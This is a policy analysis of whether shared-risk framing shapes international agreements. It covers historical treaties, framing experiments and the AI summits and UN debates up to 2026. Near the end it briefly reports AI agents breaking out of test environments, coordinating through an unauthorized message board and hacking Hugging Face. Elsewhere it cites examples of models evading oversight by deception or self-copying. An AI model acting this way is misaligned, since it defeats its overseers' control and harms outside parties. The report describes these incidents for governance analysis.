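In 1988 the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind". The same year, a conference in Toronto proposed cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that emissions had risen 32 percent by 2004. Four European countries had adopted the target individually, and none met it.

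Before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that the country should not sign a treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol did exempt them. President Clinton's government signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Sunstein uses estimates that come mainly from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. On these estimates, Kyoto's benefit to Americans would have had to be 27 times larger to cover the cost. Even with worldwide trading in emission permits, the cheapest case, Kyoto would have cost the United States $91 billion. The benefit would have been small because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

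On these figures, counting the benefits to other countries wouldn't have justified Kyoto for the United States. The treaty's benefits to the whole world came to $96 billion, less than a third of the cost to the United States alone. National and global calculations both favoured Montreal and counted against Kyoto. Neither treaty therefore shows what a government does when humanity would gain but its own country would lose, which is the case that matters most for an appeal to common survival.

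The figures for Kyoto are much more open to dispute than those for Montreal. A lower discount rate or a greater chance of abrupt warming would raise the estimated benefits substantially, and the estimates leave out the value supporters saw in the treaty as a first step towards deeper cuts. Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underrates how many more human activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss. The criticism is fair, but it gives another reason to expect resistance to Kyoto, since a government can replace a spray-can propellant much more easily than its energy supply.

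Other governments did ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but this is weak evidence that the appeal worked abroad, because many of them had little to lose. Russia's target was its 1990 level, and its emissions were already 30 percent below that, so it had permits to sell. Germany and Britain had made much of their cuts for other reasons. Britain had earlier resisted limits on CFCs but supported limits on greenhouse gases, and in both cases its position was consistent with what the limits would cost it.

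Canada's ratification is harder to explain by national interest, because meeting its target of 6 percent below 1990 emissions would be costly. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, a study of ratification in six jurisdictions including Canada, also considers electoral incentives, political institutions and policymakers' moral commitments. The appeal to common survival may have changed Canada's position without changing its conduct. In 2005 the country's emissions were 30 percent above its target, and by the time Barrett wrote, the government had given up on meeting it.

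Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at the same time, and that Kyoto did none of these. If only some countries cut emissions, factories can move to the others, and Kyoto had no trade penalty to prevent that. He contrasts this with 2003, when President Bush lifted tariffs on foreign steel shortly before the European Union was due to impose its own tariffs, under world trade rules, on products such as Florida citrus fruit. The threat worked because the Europeans had reason to carry it out. Such penalties would be harder to design for a climate treaty, since officials would have to work out the emissions behind each imported product instead of banning trade in a few chemicals.

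### The cases side by side

| Case | Appeal to a common danger | What the main powers stood to gain or lose | Result | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | World peace or world destruction | The US would give up its monopoly late, and the USSR its secret project early | No agreement | Interest, and doubt about the danger |
| Biological weapons | Global epidemics | The US gave up a weapon it valued little, and the USSR could cheat unseen | A ban without inspectors, which the USSR broke | Interest |
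| Nuclear winter | Famine for attacker and victim | Both could remove missiles they feared, and the USSR could save money | Missile treaty of 1987 | Mostly interest, with some influence on Gorbachev likely |
| Ozone | Loss of the earth's shield | The US gained greatly, while European producers feared losses until they had substitutes | Deep cuts that almost every country made | Interest, which new evidence had changed |
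| Climate | Common concern of mankind | The US faced high costs, and developing countries had no limits | Weak limits, without the US | Interest |

National interest explains most of the cases in the last column, but the test favoured that explanation. Historians can nearly always find an interest that fits what a state did, while an appeal to common survival counts as the cause only when nothing else explains the outcome.

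Five cases also can't show that appeals never matter. If appeals decided one negotiation in four, five negotiations picked at random would still include no such case about 24 percent of the time. These five are famous negotiations rather than a random sample, and a warning that stopped a dangerous project before talks began would have left no treaty to study. They also aren't independent, since the United States took part in all of them and Reagan signed both the missile treaty and the ratification of the Montreal Protocol. Laboratory games can repeat a choice many times, but with lower stakes and different people.

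### Where AI differs

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that critics of the comparison mostly point to differences between the two technologies. She answers that people can still learn from a failure such as the Baruch Plan. But the differences affect how much any of the five cases can guide AI negotiators.

Because private companies build most advanced AI, the ozone talks are a closer parallel than the atomic ones. DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it could see a market for substitutes, and then wanted its foreign competitors to face the same limits. If an AI company could make its systems safe more cheaply than its rivals could, it might do the same. But nobody has a substitute for the most powerful AI, and a company that expects to profit from it has more to lose than DuPont did, because CFCs were not especially profitable.

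AI's economic value makes it more like fossil fuels than like biological weapons. Nixon could renounce biological weapons, which his generals hardly wanted. A government that limited AI might give up much more to guard against a danger that is harder to see. After Hiroshima, everyone could see what one atomic bomb did, but Hatz reports that several scholars find no similar consensus about AI.

Violations would also be harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons, partly because AI chips aren't radioactive like uranium. A state can destroy a bomb in front of inspectors, but it can't easily prove that it has deleted the last copy of a trained model. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, is more hopeful and thinks verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Without such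 methods, a treaty would be open to the kind of cheating that undermined the ban on biological weapons.

An AI agreement might also use chips to create a trade rule like the one that helped the Montreal Protocol. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed outside. Few companies make the best chips, so restricting them would be simpler to administer than taxing the carbon in every import. But it would put less pressure on China than the Montreal rules put on most countries, because the United States already restricts the chips that China can buy. An offer to lift those restrictions would probably be a stronger inducement for Beijing, but American officials who see China as the main threat would find that hard to accept.

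## Does shared-risk framing change choices in experiments?

Researchers can't rerun the ozone talks without the warnings about skin cancer, but they can run a similar test with a survey or a game. They randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different message or danger, and compare the groups' choices. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, a large difference in their choices probably comes from what the researchers changed. These experiments are limited in realism because the participants are mostly citizens or students, and restraint costs them at most a few euros.

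### Arms-race messages for Americans

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about an AI race on 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing else. The other groups also read one of these:

- The nationalist message reported calls for the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked official memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
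- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't fully understand or control, which could lead to rapid escalation with cyber and nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization" and that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

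People then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | People | Invest more: agree / disagree | Cooperate: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
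| None | 510 | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the messages did little to change people's preferences, except that the war-risk message lowered agreement with military investment by a reported 27 percent.

The 27 percent figure matches the drop in the average score, from about 0.613 to 0.446. Zhang and Dafoe counted strong agreement as 2 and strong disagreement as −2, and assigned the overall average to people who answered "don't know." The figure can't mean percentage points, because the share who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent. The percentage drop in the average depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.613 to 3.446, or less than 5 percent. The shares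 of each answer are more informative. Strong agreement fell from 23 to 18 percent, and total disagreement rose from 14 to 20 percent.

Even that result may be partly due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

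The other messages may still have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. With about 500 people in each group, chance can produce differences in agreement of around 6 percentage points. Support for cooperation was less than 3 points higher among people who saw the common-humanity message, which is consistent with both no effect and a gain of 8 points.

The experiment was also an imperfect test of shared-risk framing. The control group had already read about a race with China, so everyone answered with a rival in mind. The war-risk and common-humanity messages both described a danger to everyone and differed only in their closing quotations, from Musk and Hawking respectively. Hawking's ended on a hopeful note, which may have reassured some readers, and the two men had different admirers. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether mentioning humanity in a warning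 makes a difference.

Many respondents saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was only −0.05, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter of the same study. The chapter suggests testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely. That seems sensible, since a government can't always arm and cooperate at the same time.

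On average, survey respondents put the chance that the two countries could cooperate at 48 percent for making AI safe and in line with human values, and 40 percent for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy. In a trust game, these expectations matter as much as what people want. A message could therefore work by making the rival seem more willing to stop, but none of the three messages was designed to do that.

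Public opinion may have changed since 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated the harmful consequences of AI among the least likely and least severe of 15 global risks. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that poll and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

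Americans' views of China may have shifted too. Seth and Quaggin's *More Americans think China world leader AI, new survey reveals* reports a later Pew survey in which 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was. People who think they are behind might respond differently to a call for restraint, so the 2018 experiment is worth repeating.

### What kind of agreement people prefer

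Polls on whether AI should be a global priority don't measure what people would give up for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulation, comes closer with a preliminary question about whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty.

Another approach is to make people choose between agreements. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom between June and August 2024. Respondents saw pairs of proposals for international rules on AI and picked the one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in these features:

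| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads | The UN, the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | Global, multilateral, domestic or none |
| Subject | User data, jobs, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risk in general |

Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, it shows how much each one affects people's choices. If respondents chose UN-led proposals 54 percent of the time and American-led ones 47 percent of the time, for instance, UN leadership would be worth 7 points. (These two percentages are invented.)

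People most strongly preferred broad participation. People in all six countries preferred the UN as leader, and support for some forms of enforcement was strong. The effects appear to have been moderate. Gallego and colleagues' charts of how often people chose proposals with each feature have scales marked from about 40 to 55 percent, where 50 percent means the feature made no difference.

The experiment didn't test framing, because it varied the agreement and not the reason for having one, but it still bears on shared-risk framing in two ways. First, a government that calls AI a danger to everybody and then proposes to lead the response itself may lose some public support at home and abroad. This fits Hobson and Corry's worry about powerful states that claim to speak for humanity. Second, the dangers people fear most aren't always the ones they most want a treaty to address. Respondents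 named autonomous weapons and job losses most often as their top concerns, but proposals to protect user data drew more support. Gallego and colleagues can't fully explain this and suggest that people may expect privacy rules to work better. If so, a frightening message will do little to raise support for a treaty that people expect to fail.

### Chinese respondents and military AI

Evidence from American voters alone can't show whether a message would work in both Washington and Beijing. The six-country survey is valuable because it includes China, though Chinese respondents may be cautious about criticizing their government's position.

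The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* cites a poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group. In that poll, 27 percent of Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and about 6 percent wanted a broader six-month pause. In a 2023 American poll, 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. The Chinese poll seems to have offered several kinds of pause to choose from, which would lower the figure for each, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks.

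*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They considered six military uses of AI that varied in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who thought AI beneficial were more supportive of its military use, as were those with hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

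This correlation doesn't show that fear of AI makes people want AI weapons. Some respondents may think AI is powerful, and therefore both dangerous and useful in war. Others may fear what an enemy would do with it. In either case, vivid accounts of the danger may not produce the support for restraint that campaigners expect.

### Extinction as a campaign message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI.

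In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people compared 18 messages on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty for a reliable ranking.

On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. The abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but the body of the paper reports that it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

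Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to human psychology. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The test also had only three messages on existential risk, so one message could have shifted the average. This happened with mental health, where a single line about an AI therapist pulled down an average that would otherwise have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other messages as best about as often as worst.

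Another limit of the method is that every choice was between messages, so the results show only which ones did better than others. A message about extinction could come last because it made people less willing to act, or it could make many people more willing to act and still come last because the messages about jobs had a stronger effect. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a group that saw no message.

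The outcome measured was also political action at home. Someone who writes to Congress about a chatbot that harmed a child might support safety tests for American companies, and Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such rules would later help against catastrophic risks. They call this contingent, since campaigns might achieve only something as small as an age limit. And if fear for jobs turned into fear of foreign competition, it could become harder to win support for an agreement with China. The experiment is good evidence that extinction is a poor slogan for a mass campaign in the United States, but much weaker evidence about how a minister would respond to a classified briefing on the same danger.

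### Imagining a crisis

Three very small pilot experiments tried something more vivid than a news article. In one, 42 people from an online community interested in AI estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the American president during a crisis in which a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China planned to give the AI control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

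Participants who read the scenario rated every form of cooperation as more likely than the other group did. They put the chance of mutual inspections at 28 percent, against 23 percent in the other group, and the chance of a joint pause at 19 percent, against 13. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. But participants were predicting what governments would do, not saying whether they supported it, and 38 percent of those who read the scenario authorized the strike.

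The other two pilots had 79 American participants in total. One used a similar crisis, and the other asked people whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, until most concluded that they would trust nobody. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation. In the crisis exercise, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized a strike, but the two groups had similar views on cooperation.

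These results are weak evidence. An experiment with 20 people in each group would often miss an effect of 20 or even 30 percentage points. Attitudes also had little room to improve, because average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Few people would probably disagree with that statement, whatever they thought about a treaty. The pilots are mainly useful as a warning for larger studies that a frightened person may support both a joint project and a military strike.

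### Games with a common danger

Laboratory games measure what people do with money rather than what they say in surveys. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known game about a shared catastrophe, which they called a collective-risk social dilemma.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later experiment using the same game, sets out the rules. Six people each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the money pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players keep what they haven't contributed. If it falls short, they may also lose their savings. The chance of that was 90 percent in some groups, 50 percent in others and 10 percent in the rest.

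A player's fair share of the target is €20, or €2 a round. The table compares what a player keeps if everyone pays that share with what they can expect to keep if nobody pays anything.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays a fair share | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

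When missing the target carried a 10 percent risk of losing their remaining money, groups that cared only about money were better off missing it. At 90 percent, reaching the target was in every player's own financial interest. If the other five had paid €100 between them, the sixth could pay €20 and keep €20, or pay nothing and expect to keep €4. But if the others paid nothing, the sixth could not reach the target alone and was better off keeping the money. Each player's best choice therefore depended on whether they could trust the others to pay.

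Half the groups facing a 90 percent risk still failed to reach the target. With only ten groups, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 20 and 80 percent, but the result is still sobering because the players knew the danger, the target and the exact cost of meeting it, and had no rival to beat.

According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target only by a small margin. This is the most expensive way to fail, because they paid for protection and didn't get it. Two governments that slowed their AI companies, but not enough, could end up in the same position.

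These games are better evidence about the effect of a danger's size than about the effect of how it is described. All the groups heard the same story about climate change, and they contributed more when the risk was greater. Shared-risk framing might have a similar effect if it makes a government see a larger danger to itself. The games give no reason to expect much from calling the danger "shared" when the government thinks the risk is small.

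Talking may also help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups of 3, 7 and 11 played a version of the game, with a target of 20 units per person. Some of them could exchange very simple messages, and this communication reversed inaction. Governments that fear a common loss may benefit from talking too. The result supports regular contact between officials more than it supports any particular wording.

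The repeat experiment gave players unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60, but kept the group's total the same. The paper's title describes the result as an unjust distribution of effort. The United States and China also have unequal computing power, and each could argue that a fair division favours its own side.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players were told that raising €120 would prevent the loss, but no AI negotiator knows how powerful a system must become before people lose control of it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

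Each group had ten players. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. In some groups the threshold was 150 chips, and in others it was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, which the players learned only after they had contributed.

When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, the ten players can reach it by contributing 15 chips each, so each spends €6 to avoid losing €15. If nine players do so, the tenth player's chips determine whether the group avoids catastrophe, and that player would lose more by holding back than by contributing.

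With an unknown threshold, no single chip is decisive, and this turns a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. Once the group has contributed 100 chips, one more lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it and €1.50 to the whole group. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group gains if everyone contributes everything, but each player gains by keeping the expensive chips.

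The players behaved much as this predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups that knew only its range gave less than they had pledged, and so little that catastrophe was almost certain. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the size of the loss uncertain instead, it made little difference.

In this game, then, knowing where the danger begins matters more than knowing exactly how bad it is. Most appeals about AI focus on how bad the harm could be. They may be necessary, because a government that expects no serious harm won't negotiate. But they don't remove the incentive to go slightly further than the other side.

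Better measurement could remove that incentive, but only if it narrowed the range enough. Here, a player's extra chip is worth €15 divided by the width of the range, so an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is 15 chips or narrower. Halving the range from 100 to 50 would double the value of each chip to €0.30 and still leave each player better off holding back. Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed in 2014 that cooperation returned only when the uncertainty was small. For AI, tests could change a great deal if they reliably showed that a system was close to escaping control, but a rough warning might change little.

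Two features of AI make the comparison less gloomy. First, fewer players may be involved. In a group of ten, a player receives a tenth of the benefit of each chip contributed, but if two equal powers share the danger, each receives half. A dilemma can still arise, but over a narrower range of costs. Second, AI risk may not have a single threshold. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) showed in theory that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether cooperation is possible. If each safety measure noticeably lowers the danger by itself, a state may find some of them worthwhile whatever its rival does.

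A third difference has the opposite implication. A state that ignores a limit on AI might gain a decisive advantage over the others. These games don't represent that incentive, because a player who holds back chips gains only a few euros.

Governments could also choose a threshold, such as a ceiling on training runs. This would differ from the game with a known threshold because a state that exceeded the ceiling by 5 percent would probably survive. The agreement would need to penalize small violations, as the ozone treaty penalized countries that did not join.

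### Simulated AI races

Role-playing exercises come closer to the choices governments face. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the future of AI, players act as governments and technology companies and decide over several rounds what to develop and whom to work with. Players have included students and people who work in government and industry. The people who run the game reported in a 2024 paper, which covered 43 games over four years, that races to develop AI were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

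Tabletop exercises are useful for revealing problems that a survey would miss, such as a government that can't control its own companies, but they are poor evidence about whether framing changes choices. The designers decide how dangerous AI is in the game, so a finding that races end badly partly reflects the rules. Facilitators' impressions also can't show what the same players would have done after a different briefing.

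Wargames can also be run as experiments. Max Lamparth and colleagues recruited more than 200 national-security experts to play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their decisions with those of language models. Their study examined escalation and the use of AI in war, but researchers could use the same method to brief some teams on the rival and others on loss of control over AI. They would need many teams, because players who discuss a decision together count as one observation. Two hundred experts in teams of five would provide only 20 teams for each briefing.

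### From citizens to negotiators

None of these experiments tested serving negotiators, so applying their results to talks between Washington and Beijing requires some guesswork. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed people in public office in 2022 and 2023, but it asked for opinions and didn't compare messages, and local officials don't negotiate with China.

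Officials may respond to messages much as other people do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed 162 comparisons from experiments that gave the same treatment to political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded in 2022 that scholars exaggerate the differences between them. His finding is a reason not to dismiss every public survey as a guide to how officials respond. If it holds for AI, a short appeal to common humanity would change officials' opinions about as little as it changed those of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents.

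A negotiator's opinion may not matter much, however. Suppose a delegate's instructions allow a ceiling no lower than six times today's largest training run, and the other side asks for five. Even if a speech about human survival persuaded the delegate completely, the delegate would still have to refuse until somebody in the capital changed the instructions. The framing has to reach the people who write those instructions. They will also hear from defence officials who warn about the rival and companies that warn about lost business, whereas participants in a survey experiment usually read one message and answer at once.

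Negotiators also have knowledge and time that survey respondents lack. They may already have considered every argument in the message, which would make its effect smaller. Or they may spend months with scientists from both countries, an experience that a single paragraph of text can't reproduce, and change their view of what endangers their own citizens. Adler thought this happened in nuclear arms control.

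A closer test would ask officials to write a delegation's instructions. Half would read a briefing that described loss of control as a danger to their own country, and half would read the same facts presented as a danger to everyone. Researchers would compare the limits and inspections each group was willing to accept. They would have to run the test in both countries, because if only one country's officials became more flexible, there might still be no agreement that both could sign. The officials would still know that their instructions would not close any data centres, so their choices might differ from those they would make in a real negotiation.

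## What did the AI summits and the United Nations turn shared-risk language into?

Governments issued joint declarations at four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and have also debated AI's dangers at the United Nations. The declarations show what states were willing to sign when a host presented AI as a common concern. None is binding, but some are more specific than others about dangers, tasks or dates.

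### The four declarations

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse of the most capable AI models or problems controlling them. It called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and therefore best addressed through cooperation. The United States and China accepted this shared-risk framing. Its commitments were vaguer. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", to develop policies suited to their own circumstances, and to meet again in 2024.

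In Seoul six months later, ministers wrote of "severe" risks instead of catastrophic harm. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government published with its companion texts, gives two examples. One is a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight, perhaps by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without precautions, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris.

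The Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) mentions neither catastrophic harm nor the thresholds. It covers access to AI, jobs, energy and market concentration, and applies only to civil uses. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) does not contain the word "risk". Governments had said at Bletchley that a deeper understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent", but the New Delhi declaration says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

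| Summit | Words for the worst harm | Uses of "risk" | Who joined, who didn't, and why | What governments took on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 18 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To cooperate, and to meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | "Severe risks", with examples | 22 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US. China attended but didn't join, for reasons that are unclear. | An ambition to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
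| Paris, February 2025 | None | 1 | About 60 countries, including China and India. The US complained of excessive regulation. The UK wanted more on security and practical governance. | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs, with no thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 0 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, China, the UK and Russia | Voluntary initiatives, with no deadline |

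None of the texts provides a way to check whether a government has done what it said it would. The word counts are a crude measure because the documents differ in length, but the drop after Seoul is too large for length to explain.

The strongest commitment came at Seoul, where ministers used a milder word than "catastrophic" but described the danger more precisely. An official can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but can't do much with "catastrophic" until someone defines it. Even so, the Seoul commitment wasn't a duty, only an ambition to write proposals that governments might consider.

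AI companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments at Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Around a dozen companies had published such policies by the Paris summit. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance.

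### Who stayed out

MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China was present at the ministers' meetings in Seoul but was not part of the agreements. One possible reason is that, in the leaders' declaration signed the day before, ten countries and the EU had promised to protect "democratic values". Another is that the ministers wanted safety institutes to share tests and methods, and China may have been reluctant to join a scheme built around American and British institutes. Neither explanation implies that the Chinese government thought AI was safer than it had at Bletchley.

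At the Paris summit, this time it was the United States and the United Kingdom that refused to sign the statement. Business Standard reported 58 signatory countries, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that worrying about safety would not win the future. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

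Britain said it refused to endorse the Paris declaration because the text was too vague about governance and national security. That was a fair description, but Britain later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was even vaguer about governance and no more explicit about national security, so Britain may have refused at Paris partly to stay close to the new American administration.

New Delhi's declaration had the most endorsers of any summit's and required the least of them. Iran and Israel both endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and a text that such bitter enemies can all accept probably doesn't require any of them to change their policies. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as one of large investments and few binding commitments.

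### The institutes that dropped the word "safety"

The summits led to lasting institutions more than to promises between states. After Bletchley, the UK government told Parliament in a written statement that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and had commissioned a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio. That review became the *International AI Safety Report*. The United States set up its own institute at about the same time. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes, which did not include China.

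In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias or freedom of speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to study risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. In December the international network of safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

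Much of the work on extreme dangers continued under the new names, though the names look like a retreat from shared risk to national interest. The British institute still studies loss of control, and the members of the network have tested AI agents together. In September 2026 the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that the institute was working "hand in glove with the United States and the leading labs" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

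The national framing did affect relations with China. The American centre examines Chinese models for security weaknesses and compares their performance with American models. In 2025 it published a critical assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek. This work may be useful, but it makes the centre an unlikely host for joint tests with Chinese scientists.

### A scientific panel, a dialogue and a Chinese proposal

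The UN brings in the states that the early summits left out. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a 39-member advisory body in 2023 to serve for one year, and in 2025 a resolution of the General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

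The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but don't prescribe policy. The Assembly limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. They can therefore examine loss of control in a company's data centre but have no mandate to examine AI in nuclear warning systems, where a failure could start a war.

The United States didn't block the resolution in 2025, but in February 2026 it voted against the panel's membership, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. By contrast, China's deputy foreign minister called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant step forward in global AI governance" at the Dialogue's launch (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

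*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a brief that the panel had produced by September 2026 on an attack that July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel can give ministers from countries without AI laboratories an account that doesn't come from OpenAI or the US government, though it can't stop the next attack.

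In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries develop AI. It would give China the kind of influence over an agenda that summit hosts had. A speech that Fudan University (2026) published after the 2026 AI conference in Shanghai ties China's AI initiatives to "a community with a shared future for mankind" and calls them a contribution of Chinese wisdom. The appeal to humanity may be sincere, but it also raises China's standing.

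### The companies at the Security Council

The Security Council has discussed AI several times since 2023. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* summarized speakers at the Council in September 2025 as saying that misused or weaponized AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". In December 2025, only four of the Council's 15 members signed a joint statement on AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* lists them as Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece.

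On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI, including loss of control. France, which held the rotating presidency, called the meeting because of the summer's incidents, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said in ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). A European diplomat told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the purpose was to show how loss of control could affect both international security and the security of individual states. The diplomat's worst case was a war triggered by interacting algorithms.

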